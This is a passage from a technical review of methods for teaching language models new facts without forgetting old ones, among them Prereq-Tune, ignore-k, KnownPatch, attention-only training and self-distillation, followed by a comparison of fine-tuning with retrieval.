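2. Train a "knowledge adapter" on these statements.
3. Freeze the knowledge adapter but leave it attached, and train a "skill adapter" to write the biographies.
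4. Remove the knowledge adapter. The finished model consists of the original weights and the skill adapter.

In step 3 the model already has every fact in the target biography, so training doesn't reward it for making things up. Step 4 is riskier because the skill adapter learned to use facts from the knowledge adapter and must now use facts from pre-training.

To strengthen the skill adapter's use of stored facts, Liu and colleagues invented people and trained several knowledge adapters with different facts about each one. One adapter might hold only the birth year of the fictional Avery Linwood, and another only the birthplace. The request, "Generate a biography for Avery Linwood", stays the same, but the target answer depends on which knowledge adapter is attached. The skill adapter can't lower its loss by memorising one answer, so it has to learn to state the facts held in whichever knowledge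 adapter is attached. The people have to be invented because a base model may already have learned a real person's birthplace, even if the knowledge adapter omits it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B. They scored long answers with FActScore, after removing vague claims that can inflate scores, and answers to short questions by exact match. They reran the other methods themselves for comparison.

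| Training method | True claims in biographies | Claims per biography | True claims on medical subjects | Short questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| FLAME | 30.3% | 18.2 | 67.9% | not tested |
| Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning | 33.2% | 20.9 | 70.0% | not tested |
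| Invented people, without the knowledge step | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

Multiplying the columns gives about 7.2 true and 8.8 false claims per biography for Prereq-Tune, compared with 6.8 and 14.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the gain comes from making fewer false claims. Shorter answers don't explain all of the gain, because Prereq-Tune was also the most accurate when Liu and colleagues trained each method to write at several lengths. On short questions the gain was only 1.5 points.

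The model in the fifth row was trained on the same invented people that Prereq-Tune used for biographies, so comparing the two shows how much the knowledge step matters. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since that model also used the training settings chosen for Prereq-Tune. Prereq-Tune improved with more invented examples, while direct training on them got worse.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the skill adapter uses the attached knowledge. They trained two new knowledge adapters on conflicting facts about invented people who were not in the skill adapter's training data. One adapter's data described Mira Telka as an astrophysicist, and the other's described her as an architect. With either adapter attached, the model gave the answer that adapter was trained on about 95% of the time. With neither attached, it did no better than a model that had never been trained on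 these people.

The skill adapter stored almost none of the new facts. Without a knowledge adapter, the model answered 4.0% of the questions about people in its own training data, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on them directly. The knowledge adapter must therefore stay attached for the model to know the new facts. The Telka test doesn't show how an attached knowledge adapter affects what the model knows about real people, and training that adapter is still training on unfamiliar facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that low-rank adapters prevented only about a third of the forgetting, so the model may still forget old facts whenever the adapter is in use.

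Liu and colleagues also taught the model to say "I don't know" about invented facts that they had left out of the adapter. This worked slightly better than refusal training on real facts. The model correctly answered 54.9% of the questions it knew the answers to, compared with 53.2%, and refused 33.6% of them, compared with 35.5%.

### Rewriting surprising text and undoing the largest changes

Sun and colleagues tried to stop a new fact from spreading into unrelated answers. Surprising words spread most, so their stepping-stone method uses a language model to rewrite the text. The rewritten text explains the idea first and uses a closely related word before the surprising one, which makes the surprising word easier to predict.

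One training text claims that the primary colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first calls the banana "a bright red-orange color" and then says vermilion describes it more accurately. "Vermilion" is much easier for the model to predict after "red-orange", so learning the word should require a smaller correction.

This stepping-stone rewriting produced the cuts in priming reported earlier. Sun and colleagues compared it with two other ways of adding text. One reworded the story and shuffled its sentences, and the other spelled out what would follow if the story were true, such as textbooks on colour needing revision. Both reduced priming less than the stepping stones did. The stepping-stone method requires another model to rewrite every surprising text, and it makes the training text longer.

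Their other method, ignore-k, changes the weights after training instead of changing the training text. The developer saves the weights, trains for 20 steps, and then restores the 8% of weights that changed most to their saved values. The median priming score fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in the two-billion-weight Gemma and about 50% in the seven-billion-weight Llama. Restoring only the 4% that changed most helped little in PaLM 2.

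These are cuts in a ratio, so a lot of priming can remain. In the earlier invented example, a text made "vermilion" 300 times as likely in unrelated sentences. It would still make the word about 12 times as likely after a 96% cut and 150 times as likely after a 50% cut.

The result surprised Sun and colleagues, who had expected the largest changes to matter most for learning. When they kept only the largest 15%, both the memorised text and the priming remained. When they kept only the next 15%, priming fell. They have no explanation for this. Perhaps many small changes are enough to store a single text, while the largest ones also affect other prompts.

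Both methods reduced learning only slightly, which Sun and colleagues measured by the keyword's probability at the end of the original text. After ignore-k, the model also predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. But completing one sentence is a weak test of whether the model can use the fact to answer a differently worded question. The measure of damage is also narrow, because it only counts the keyword appearing where it doesn't belong, and a model could lose an old answer without replacing it with that word.

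### Putting familiar facts last

KnownPatch, a method from Dang and colleagues, changes only the order of the training data. It trains the model on unfamiliar facts first and ends with a small batch of familiar ones, because familiar facts strengthen the model's attention to the name in a question.

They tested it on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in a worst case, where all the facts before the patch were unfamiliar. The familiar facts made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data. For comparison, they trained one model on the same mixture in random order and another on familiar facts alone.

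With a 20% patch, accuracy on the invented people's attributes came close to that of the model trained only on familiar facts, and accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions was slightly higher. The model trained on the shuffled mixture did worse on both, although it was trained on the same questions. Even a 5% patch gave much better results than shuffling. The patch also helped on attributes it did not cover.

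The order of training examples matters because an example changes the weights more when the model's current error on it is larger. A familiar question that the model has just begun to miss therefore produces a large correction. In KnownPatch, no unfamiliar examples follow to undo that correction, whereas in a shuffled dataset that is 80% unfamiliar, the next batch immediately pushes the model the other way.

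KnownPatch repairs damage through more fine-tuning, which may overwrite some of the new facts. Dang and colleagues concentrate on old facts and attention. They also trained for only three epochs, and in their earlier experiments a model had memorised only about half of its unfamiliar facts by then. Their results are therefore good evidence that a late patch restores old answers, but much weaker evidence that the model ends up with both old and new ones. The developer also has to find facts that the model knows, though a 5% patch needs few of them.

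### Training only the attention layers

Kaplan and colleagues offer separate remedies for developers who don't want a model to learn new facts and for those who do. For the first group, they suggest training only the attention layers, which taught the small Qwen model the answer format but almost no new facts.

They also tried smaller groups of weights. An attention layer has four matrices, and each of Qwen's feed-forward layers has two input matrices for the keys and one output matrix for the values. The table gives the percentage accuracy at the end of training.

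| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known training questions | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, familiar data only | none in the data | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward input matrices | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward output matrix | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| All attention matrices | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| One attention matrix | 0.5–0.6 | 91.2–94.4 | 90.1–92.7 |

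Training only the attention layers prevented nearly all the forgetting. In the table, models that learned more new facts mostly forgot more old ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how much the model learns, regardless of which weights are trained. The models in the bottom row are an exception because they learned the fewest new facts but did slightly worse on old ones than the model with all its attention layers trained. They also scored lowest on the known training questions, so they had probably not fully learned the format.

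The 93.1% accuracy of attention-only training almost exactly matches the peak accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, so for short factual questions the method does about as well as early stopping. But attention-only training lets the developer keep training when other tasks in the data need more epochs.

The method's reliability on larger models is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single matrix on those models, but they report single-matrix figures only for the small Qwen, where training the whole block worked just as well.

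### Staying close to an earlier copy

Their remedy for developers who want the new facts is self-distillation. The idea comes from research on continual learning, which studies how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The developer first fine-tunes the model for one epoch on familiar facts, so that it learns the answer format, and saves a frozen copy called the teacher. Training then continues on familiar and unfamiliar facts together, with the loss

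L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL( p_teacher ‖ p_model )

- L_task is the ordinary next-token loss.
- p_teacher and p_model are the probabilities that the teacher and the current model give to every possible next token, computed at temperature τ.
- KL( p ‖ q ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.
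- τ is 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities, so the comparison concentrates on the teacher's most likely answers. The factor τ² adjusts the size of the term.
- λ, which is 1, sets the weight of the penalty against the task.

The two terms conflict on an unfamiliar fact. Suppose the correct answer to where Bergadena is, according to the training data, is Greece, but the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.5 and Greece and four other countries 0.1 each. The task term raises Greece's score by one minus its current probability. The penalty lowers it by half the difference between the current model's and the teacher's sharpened probabilities for Greece. If both terms average over the same tokens, they cancel out when the current model gives Greece a probability of about 0.62 and Italy about 0.31.

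Ordinary training would instead keep pushing the probability of Greece toward 1 and that of Italy toward 0. With these settings, the penalty's push on the target never exceeds 0.5, so the target always ends up with a probability of at least 0.5. The model therefore gives the new answer when it decodes greedily. But it gives that answer a lower probability than an ordinarily trained model would, and might still answer "Italy" when sampled. An accuracy score doesn't show this difference.

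After 50 epochs of self-distillation, the small Qwen had learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on held-out known facts was 90.8%, about two points below the peak of 93%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost about 15 points. Compared with the model trained only on familiar facts, self-distillation lost 5.0 points and ordinary fine-tuning lost 17.8. By this stricter comparison, self-distillation prevented about 70% of the loss, far more than the other methods that Kaplan and colleagues tried while teaching the new facts.

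With self-distillation, the two larger models kept about 95% of their held-out known facts, about ten points more than without it. The gain was larger on MaybeKnown facts, which a model recalls unreliably. On these, the small Qwen ended at about 58% with self-distillation and 43% without it, and the larger models ended at 62–65% compared with 45–49%. On WeaklyKnown facts, the models ended at about 13% or 14% with or without self-distillation.

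If the teacher is a copy of the model from before any fine-tuning, the penalty keeps the model close to a version that hasn't learned the format, so the model learns new facts slowly and scores worst on old ones. A copy taken after the first epoch preserved the old facts best in this comparison, and later copies preserved fewer. A smaller penalty weight λ let the model learn faster but made it forget more, while a λ of 1.5 reduced forgetting but required many more epochs.

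Self-distillation also needs memory for a second copy of the model, the teacher, and an extra pass through it for every batch. That pass should add roughly a third to the computation in each training step, since the teacher only makes predictions and never updates its weights.

### Why limits on the weights did worse

A simpler way to keep a model close to its earlier version is to limit how far its weights move. Kaplan and colleagues tried four such methods on the small Qwen model.

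A distance penalty adds to the loss the squared difference between each weight and its value in the saved copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but penalises changes more for weights that seem important for old knowledge. Estimating that importance properly requires the pre-training data, so the experiment used a sample of the familiar fine-tuning facts instead. Weight decay shrinks all weights toward zero during training. The fourth method trains low-rank adapters on every layer. The table shows each method at its best setting.

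| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Distance penalty | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Low-rank adapters | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Stronger settings did not close the gap. With a much larger penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept 86.9% of the old facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. The strongest weight decay stopped the model from learning altogether. EWC might do better with a real sample of pre-training data, which few developers have.

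The associative-memory account may explain why these methods fail. The size of the weight change for one new fact depends on the lengths of the new subject's key and the answer vectors, not on how much the new key overlaps with old ones. If their keys have the same length, a distance penalty therefore restrains a step on Bergadena and a step on a random identifier equally, although only the first changes the answer for Milan much.

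Self-distillation instead limits changes in the model's answers, where the interference causes errors. This does not fully explain why old facts survive, because the penalty is computed only on the training questions and does not cover the answer for Milan. Kaplan and colleagues argue that Milan is protected because its representation resembles those of the new towns. If the model still assigns substantial probability to Bergadena being in Italy, training has put less pressure on it to change its answers for similar names.

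Another experiment, on 10,000 invented, name-like towns, supports the emphasis on likely answers. When the penalty applied only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 150,000, the model lost about three points on held-out facts, roughly as few as with the full penalty. With 76 randomly chosen tokens, it lost about ten points, as it did with ordinary fine-tuning and with the distance penalty.

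### A test on ordinary instructions

Short factual questions make up only a small part of most fine-tuning data, so Kaplan and colleagues also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, Stanford's 2023 collection of varied instructions and answers. They trained the small Qwen for five epochs and kept the self-distillation settings from the earlier experiments. They applied both remedies to the raw data, so a developer does not need to sort the facts into familiar and unfamiliar first.

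To measure forgetting, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model find the factual examples and turn them into short questions. They held out 1,000 of these questions and scored the models on the 229 that the base model knew best. For 200 other instructions, the same Llama model compared each Qwen model's answers with reference answers. The preference rate is the share of these comparisons that the Qwen model won, counting a tie as half a win.

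| Training method | Preference rate, epoch 4 | Known facts right, epoch 3 | Known facts right, epoch 4 | Known facts right, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

The base model had a preference rate of about 39% and got 82% of the facts right. It had answered all of these facts correctly under every SliCK prompt, so the 18% it missed probably reflects a difference in how the test posed the questions.

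Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest factual accuracy of any model at epoch 3 but lost 6.6 points in the next epoch. Stopping at epoch 3 would have protected the known facts as well as either remedy did, but Kaplan and colleagues chose epoch 4 because it gave the best preference rates for ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation. Gekhman and colleagues had anticipated this conflict between tasks. The choice of epoch matters less with self-distillation, because its factual accuracy stayed nearly constant over the last three epochs.

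The evidence is thin, however. Self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning were each run only once, and the final gap between them is 5.7 points, or 13 questions out of 229. The difference in their preference rates is within the noise, since the same untrained model scored 39.8%, 38.8% and 37.8% in three evaluations. Attention-only training probably makes the answers a little less helpful, though. The test also doesn't measure how many of Alpaca's unfamiliar facts each model learned, so it shows that self-distillation protects old knowledge on realistic data, but not that it still teaches new knowledge there.

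### The methods side by side

The groups used different models, data and measures of damage, so the results below can't be ranked by their numbers. Self-distillation has the strongest evidence that it adds new facts and keeps old ones, because Kaplan and colleagues tested the same models on new and old facts and compared the method with several alternatives. Prereq-Tune is a better fit when the developer wants the skill without the facts, or wants to be able to attach and remove the facts.

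| Method | Are the new facts learned? | What the model keeps | What the developer needs beforehand | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prereq-Tune | Only while the knowledge adapter is attached; then about 95% on invented people | 45% true claims in biographies, against 33% with ordinary fine-tuning | Separate statements of the facts, with paraphrases | Llama 3 8B |
| Stepping-stone rewriting | Yes, judged by completing the original text | Median priming 50–75% lower; old facts not measured | Another model to rewrite the text | PaLM 2, Gemma 2B, Llama 7B |
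| Ignore-k | Yes, judged by completing the original text | Median priming about 50–96% lower; old facts not measured | A saved copy of the weights | PaLM 2, Gemma 2B, Llama 7B |
| KnownPatch | Uncertain; the patch may overwrite some | Old facts nearly as accurate as after training on familiar facts alone, with a 20% patch | Familiar facts equal to 5–20% of the training data | Qwen 2.5 1.5B in the main tests |
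| Attention layers only | Almost none (1%) | 93.1% of held-out known facts | Nothing extra | Qwen 2.5 1.5B; a single matrix in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Self-distillation | Yes (93.4%) | 90.8% of held-out known facts, against 78.0% with ordinary fine-tuning | A copy of the model after one epoch, and memory to run it | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |

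## Storing new facts in the weights or retrieving them, 2023 to 2026

Even with self-distillation, the small Qwen model scored about five points lower on its old facts than it did after training on familiar facts alone. Retrieval avoids that loss because it puts a passage in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

Retrieval has its own errors, but each affects only the question being asked. The search may miss the right passage, or return a wrong or outdated one that the model then repeats. The model may also misread a correct passage or rely on what it learned in training instead. Tang, Wu and Han (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often models fail even when given the right passage. They used 600 questions that a language model wrote about 300 news articles from 2025. The seven-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 answered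 69.8% of them correctly with the passage and 15.8% without it.

### An early comparison on events from 2023

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared fine-tuning with retrieval on the same facts. They used Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, which the three models they tested had not seen. The models were the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Microsoft's Orca 2. GPT-4 wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from passages in the articles, and 910 questions remained after a manual check.

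To store the facts in the weights, the researchers continued pre-training the models for up to five epochs. One version of the training data contained only the articles, and another added ten paraphrases of each passage. For retrieval, a separate model turned every passage and question into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar texts. The system then added the passages closest to the question to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

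| Model | Nothing added | Retrieval only | Trained on articles | Trained on articles and paraphrases | Trained with paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 23 to 42 percentage points, and training with paraphrases raised it by 4 to 11. Training on the articles without paraphrases lowered Llama 2's accuracy to below the 25% expected from guessing.

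As the last column shows, all three models scored 4.5 to 6.5 points lower with retrieval after training than with retrieval alone, although the search system was the same. Llama 2 trained on the plain articles fell much further, from 58.5% to 32.6%. Training seems to have made the models worse at using retrieved passages. Ovadia and colleagues suggest forgetting as one cause of the weak results from training. They also tested the models on subjects that pre-training had covered, but did not count the facts that the models knew before the extra training and lost afterwards.

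The design favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the search index. On five subjects from MMLU, where no passage was sure to contain the answer, the gains were smaller. Mistral's score on anatomy rose from 55.6% to 68.1% with retrieval and to 57.0% with training. The best number of passages to retrieve varied between tests without a pattern, and the published scores use the best number for each test, which slightly inflates the results for retrieval. With a single passage, Mistral scored 45.0% on chemistry, slightly below its 47.0% without retrieval.

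### Why a fact needs many restatements

For every model, accuracy on the 2023 events rose with each increase in the number of paraphrases. This may be because a model can lower its next-token training loss by memorising individual sentences. For example, training on "Benedict is a city in Hubbard County" raises the probability of "Hubbard" after those exact words, but the model may still fail on "Which county includes Benedict?", where the words around the name are different.

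If ten passages state the fact in ten ways, they all still link the same two names, so learning that link lowers the loss on all ten. Some will also put the county first, which teaches the model to get from Hubbard County to Benedict. This helps because a model trained on a fact in one order often can't state it in the other.

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, studied how many times a small collection of texts must be restated for a model to learn its facts. They used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, 468 questions, and the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Continued pre-training on the articles alone helped only modestly. They then had a language model rewrite every article up to 40 times, using four prompts that asked for simple language, encyclopaedic prose, dense prose, and questions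 with answers. Accuracy rose with the number of rewrites and came close to that of retrieving whole articles, which was nearly as accurate as giving the model the right article every time.

Most of the extra gain that Abonizio and colleagues attribute to the variety of prompts seems to come from the question-and-answer prompt. Without it, the other three did about as well as one prompt that asked for a plain paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the test questions as well as the training questions and answers, so the two sets may overlap. The plain paraphrases worked equally well whether GPT-4o or Llama 2 wrote them, so a developer may not need a stronger model to write them.

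In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that variety helps, because they held the amount of text constant. They wrote seven prompts, asking for things like key concepts, a case study, a discussion between two readers, or a teacher's explanation, and had a model apply them repeatedly to 200 short Wikipedia passages. They then trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 22 million tokens of the generated text and asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages. Accuracy was between 79.0% and 85.5% with text from any single prompt, and 87.7% with an equal mixture of all seven.

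They also found that more text stops helping when it is repetitive. An earlier method, SEAL, uses reinforcement learning to train its generator to produce the rewrites that work best. It did better than SPA with few rewrites, but its generator converged on near-identical texts and its accuracy stalled at 74.2%. With the same amount of text, 120 million tokens, SPA reached 91.3%.

### The cost of each fact

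Before it was trained on the passages, Qwen answered 31.3% of the SPA questions correctly, or 91.4% with the passage in its prompt. Training on five rewrites of each passage raised the 31.3% to 58.2%, 27 rewrites raised it to 70.7%, and 3,200 raised it to 91.3%. The 3,200 rewrites contained about 4,000 times as much text as the passages.

If each question tests one fact, the 22-million-token run used about 22,600 tokens per fact and the 120-million-token run about 123,000. The additional 98 million tokens raised accuracy by 3.6 points, or 35 questions, which is about 2.8 million tokens per additional correct answer. These figures somewhat overstate the tokens needed, because the passages also contain facts that no question tested. The developer pays both to generate the tokens and to train on them.

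Longer passages made the target harder to reach. Tang and colleagues generated 455 million tokens of training text from 265 documents of about 5,000 tokens each, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose only from 39.3% to 57.0%.

Restatement may also make a model's old facts more or less reliable. Dang and colleagues found that ten times as much continued pre-training turned a mild loss into a severe one, which suggests that thousands of rewrites could do a lot of damage. But Sun and colleagues found that paraphrased text spread less into unrelated answers. The SPA benchmarks test only knowledge of the new documents, so they can't show which effect is larger.

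### Large collections and questions with several steps

Finding one passage among a few thousand is easier than finding it in a large archive. In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested both storing facts in the weights and retrieving them, using about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025, some 342 million tokens, along with English translations. GPT-5 wrote 10,000 test questions. The table gives the percentage of English questions that two sizes of Qwen 3 answered correctly, and the seconds until the first token of the reply.

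| Method | 8 billion weights: correct | Seconds | 14 billion weights: correct | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 6.8 | 0.30 | 7.3 | 0.57 |
| Low-rank adapters | 21.4 | 0.34 | 22.7 | 0.65 |
| Training all the weights | 26.9 | 0.39 | 28.8 | 0.60 |
| Retrieval, one passage | 33.8 | 1.81 | 31.8 | 2.60 |
| Retrieval, best three of ten passages | 39.5 | 4.05 | 38.3 | 4.85 |
| RING | 35.1 | 0.40 | 41.2 | 0.78 |

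Retrieval with a single passage beat ordinary training by only 7 points on the smaller model and 3 on the larger. When a second model picked the best three of ten passages, the lead grew to 13 and 9 points, but response time more than doubled on the smaller model and nearly doubled on the larger.

RING keeps the new facts inside the model but apart from the old ones. Xu and colleagues copied the feed-forward layers, froze the originals, and trained the copy on the news. A small router selects which of the two to use for each token and layer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out the relevant passage from memory before it answers. Without the reinforcement learning, RING scored 28.4% on the smaller model, little better than training all the weights. The feed-forward weights that held the news stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so many of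 the facts were already in the model and it had failed to recall them.

Xu and colleagues describe RING as matching or beating retrieval, which holds for the larger model in English. On the smaller model, RING trailed the best retrieval system by 4.4 points in English and 8.7 in Chinese. The reported times also understate how long RING takes to answer, because they measure the wait for the first token, which belongs to the recalled passage. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a 200-token passage takes four seconds to write, which would make RING slightly slower to start its answer than the slowest retrieval system in the table. Ordinary training does not have this delay, because the model answers directly.

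Questions that combine several facts should be harder for retrieval, because the search has to find every relevant passage. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024. The three models they tested, each with seven billion weights, answered 28% to 33% of the questions correctly with no added information, 32% to 39% after continued pre-training, 65% to 75% with retrieval, and 81% to 88% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers.

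That last result is the strongest support for storing facts in the weights in any of these comparisons, but the experiment can't show that the models had learned the events. Yang and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters on the attention layers, a method that stored almost no new facts in Kaplan and colleagues' small Qwen, though it stored more in larger models. Also, one language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions from the same event descriptions, so the fine-tuned models may have learned how a correct option in a machine-written quiz tends to differ from the wrong ones. Testing them on events that never appeared in the training questions would show how much of the gain came from such patterns.

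### The case for the weights

A model that has stored a fact can use it without waiting for a search. Qwen 3 with eight billion weights produced its first token after 0.39 seconds when all its weights had been trained, and after 1.81 seconds when it retrieved one passage. Retrieval also makes the prompt longer, and attention computation grows with the square of its length. This extra computation recurs with every question, whereas training happens once, so its computation per question falls as the number of questions grows. A trained model also needs no index, embedding model or search server, so it can run on a device with no connection.

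The need to reason across several facts is another argument for storing them in the weights. A search starts from the words of the question, which may not resemble the fact that matters. To find which sheriff is responsible for a singer's home town, for example, a retrieval system must first find the town, then the county, and then the sheriff. A model with all three facts in its weights could in principle connect them in one pass. A retrieval system can search repeatedly, but each round adds to the wait. Some facts also never prompt a search. A person planning a route doesn't ask whether a certain bridge has closed, so the model would need to know this already.

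The evidence that storing facts in the weights helps models answer questions that combine several facts is mixed. SPA raised Qwen 2.5's score from 60.9% to 86.6% on questions that combine facts from several news articles, but it was compared with other training methods, not with retrieval. Tang, Wu and Han gave models the correct documents for multi-step questions, either as text or as small adapters trained on each document. On one set of questions, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 got 57.0% right with the text and 30.7% with the adapters.

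### The case for retrieval

Retrieval cannot cause factual forgetting, and it makes new facts easy to change. Adding or deleting a document takes effect at the next question, while a trained model keeps giving the old answer until someone retrains it. Developers also have no simple way to remove a single fact from a trained model. The same index works with any model, but developers must repeat the training when they replace the model.

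When a retrieved passage is in the prompt, users can check the answer against it, and developers can see whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from the model misreading the passage. RING's recalled passages look like evidence, but Xu and colleagues warn that the model may compress or distort them, and that applications that need exact citations may be better served by checking against an outside source.

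Facts stored in the weights can also interfere with later retrieval. If a company trains a model on this year's prices and retrieves updated prices next year, the retrieved passage will contradict what the model learned. Storing the prices only in the index would avoid this conflict.

### Storing new facts beside the old weights

Several groups have tried to get the benefits of both routes by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding new components. RING, for example, adds a second set of feed-forward layers. The model could still answer an old question wrongly if its router sends that question to the new layers.

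Tang, Wu and Han studied another approach, in which the developer trains a small low-rank adapter on each document in advance. When a question arrives, the system searches for relevant documents, attaches their adapters, and removes them after answering. Removing an adapter restores any old facts it disturbed. On the 2025 news questions, the seven-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 got 20.3% right with adapters alone, 69.8% with text alone and 77.2% with both.

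The weak result for adapters alone is consistent with the work on restatement, since each adapter saw only one rewrite of its document and three question-answer pairs. The gain from using both the text and the document adapter is harder to interpret, because training on questions and answers may teach the model how to answer from any document. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained one general adapter on 400 examples of the same kind. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, text plus the general adapter scored 47.3% on one set of multi-step questions, compared with 40.0% for text plus the document adapters. With the seven-billion-weight model, the document adapters did better, 64.0% to 54.3%. Some of the gain therefore comes from training on the specific document and some from practice at answering.

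The same researchers found that the usual score had made adapters look better than they were. It measures word overlap with the reference answer, so it gives long replies lower scores, and models with adapters tend to give short answers. In one example, a correct full-sentence answer scored 0.33 and a correct two-word answer scored 1.0. The researchers do report two advantages for adapters beyond accuracy. Models with adapters followed the retrieved text more faithfully when it contradicted what they would have answered without it, and irrelevant passages misled them less.

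In *Generation-Augmented Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize both fine-tuning and retrieval. They argue that fine-tuning requires new checks after every update, and that retrieval splits documents into pieces that compete for space in the prompt. Their method, GAG, trains a small separate model on each specialist field. When a question falls in that field, the small model writes background notes, and the system compresses the small model's internal vectors into a fixed number of slots in the large model's input. The large model never receives the notes as text, and its weights never change. In tests on catalytic materials and vaccine ingredients, the researchers report better answers than from retrieval or adapters, with no loss on general questions. The small model still has to learn the new facts, but losing old ones matters much less there than in the large model.

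### Which comparisons looked for lost facts

A comparison that tests only new facts will understate the drawbacks of training. The table lists what each group tested besides the new material.

| Group | Test of older knowledge |
|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Exam questions in five subjects, after training on articles about the same subjects |
| Abonizio and colleagues | Average score on seven tests of general ability |
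| Tang and colleagues (SPA) | None in the three main benchmarks |
| Xu and colleagues (RING) | Accuracy on news questions as the model took in more news |
| Yang and colleagues | School science questions, after training on the same science material |
| Tang and colleagues (adapters) | Not needed for lasting damage, since the adapters come off |
| Li and colleagues (GAG) | General questions, with the large model frozen |

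Only Abonizio and colleagues both changed the model's weights and tested it on unrelated material. A small amount of training slightly raised the average score on their seven tests, probably because the scoring favours models trained on plain next-token prediction. The average then tended to fall as the amount of training text grew. They conclude that training on varied rewrites avoids catastrophic forgetting, which is more optimistic than that trend suggests.

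Retrieval lowered the same average more than all but one of the training methods did. In this test the system placed the closest news text before every question, including common-sense questions unrelated to the news. The result is a valid concern for systems that always search, but a system that searched only when needed would avoid most of the loss.

The seven tests cover areas such as elementary science, common sense and reading, so a model could lose a fact such as Milan's location without scoring lower. None of these groups counted the facts a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. The only experiments that counted them had no retrieval system for comparison, so a developer has to combine the two bodies of evidence.

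### A decision about 10,000 facts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 new facts about places whose names resemble those of places the model already knows. Users may ask about these places rarely or constantly, and the facts may change every month or never. The estimate below depends on five assumptions, and the numbers in the third and fourth are invented.

1. Storing the facts costs 10.3 points of accuracy on old facts of the same kind, the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured for 10,000 name-like towns. Self-distillation cuts this to about 3 points. Other questions are unaffected.
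2. A trained model answers questions about the new facts as well as a model that has the right passage, as in the largest SPA run.
3. Failed searches cost retrieval 15 points on the new facts.
4. One question in ten concerns old facts of the same kind, and the system searches only for questions about the new ones.
5. Training takes 22,600 tokens per fact, as in the smaller SPA run, or 226 million tokens in all.

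If 1,000 of every 10,000 questions concern old facts similar to the new ones, ordinary training loses 103 correct answers to those questions, and self-distillation loses 30. On the new facts, training gains 1.5 correct answers over retrieval if users ask about them in 10 of the 10,000 questions, and 450 if they ask in 3,000. Training therefore gives more correct answers overall when the new facts make up more than about 7% of questions, or 2% with self-distillation. If the search never failed, training would never be more accurate than retrieval.

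The amount of computation retrieval needs depends on how much text it adds to each prompt. One passage of the length used in SPA has about 150 tokens, while the system built by Yang and colleagues supplied four chunks of up to 1,000 tokens each. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one. Not counting the computation needed to write the restatements, retrieval uses as much as training after about 170,000 questions with the long prompts and 4.5 million with the short ones. Reaching that point takes at least 14 years at 1,000 questions a month, and between four hours and five days at a million a day.

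| | Facts never change | Facts change monthly |
|---|---|---|
| **Users rarely ask** | Retrieval, since training loses at least 20 old answers for each new one it gains | Retrieval, since training would also have to be repeated 12 times a year |
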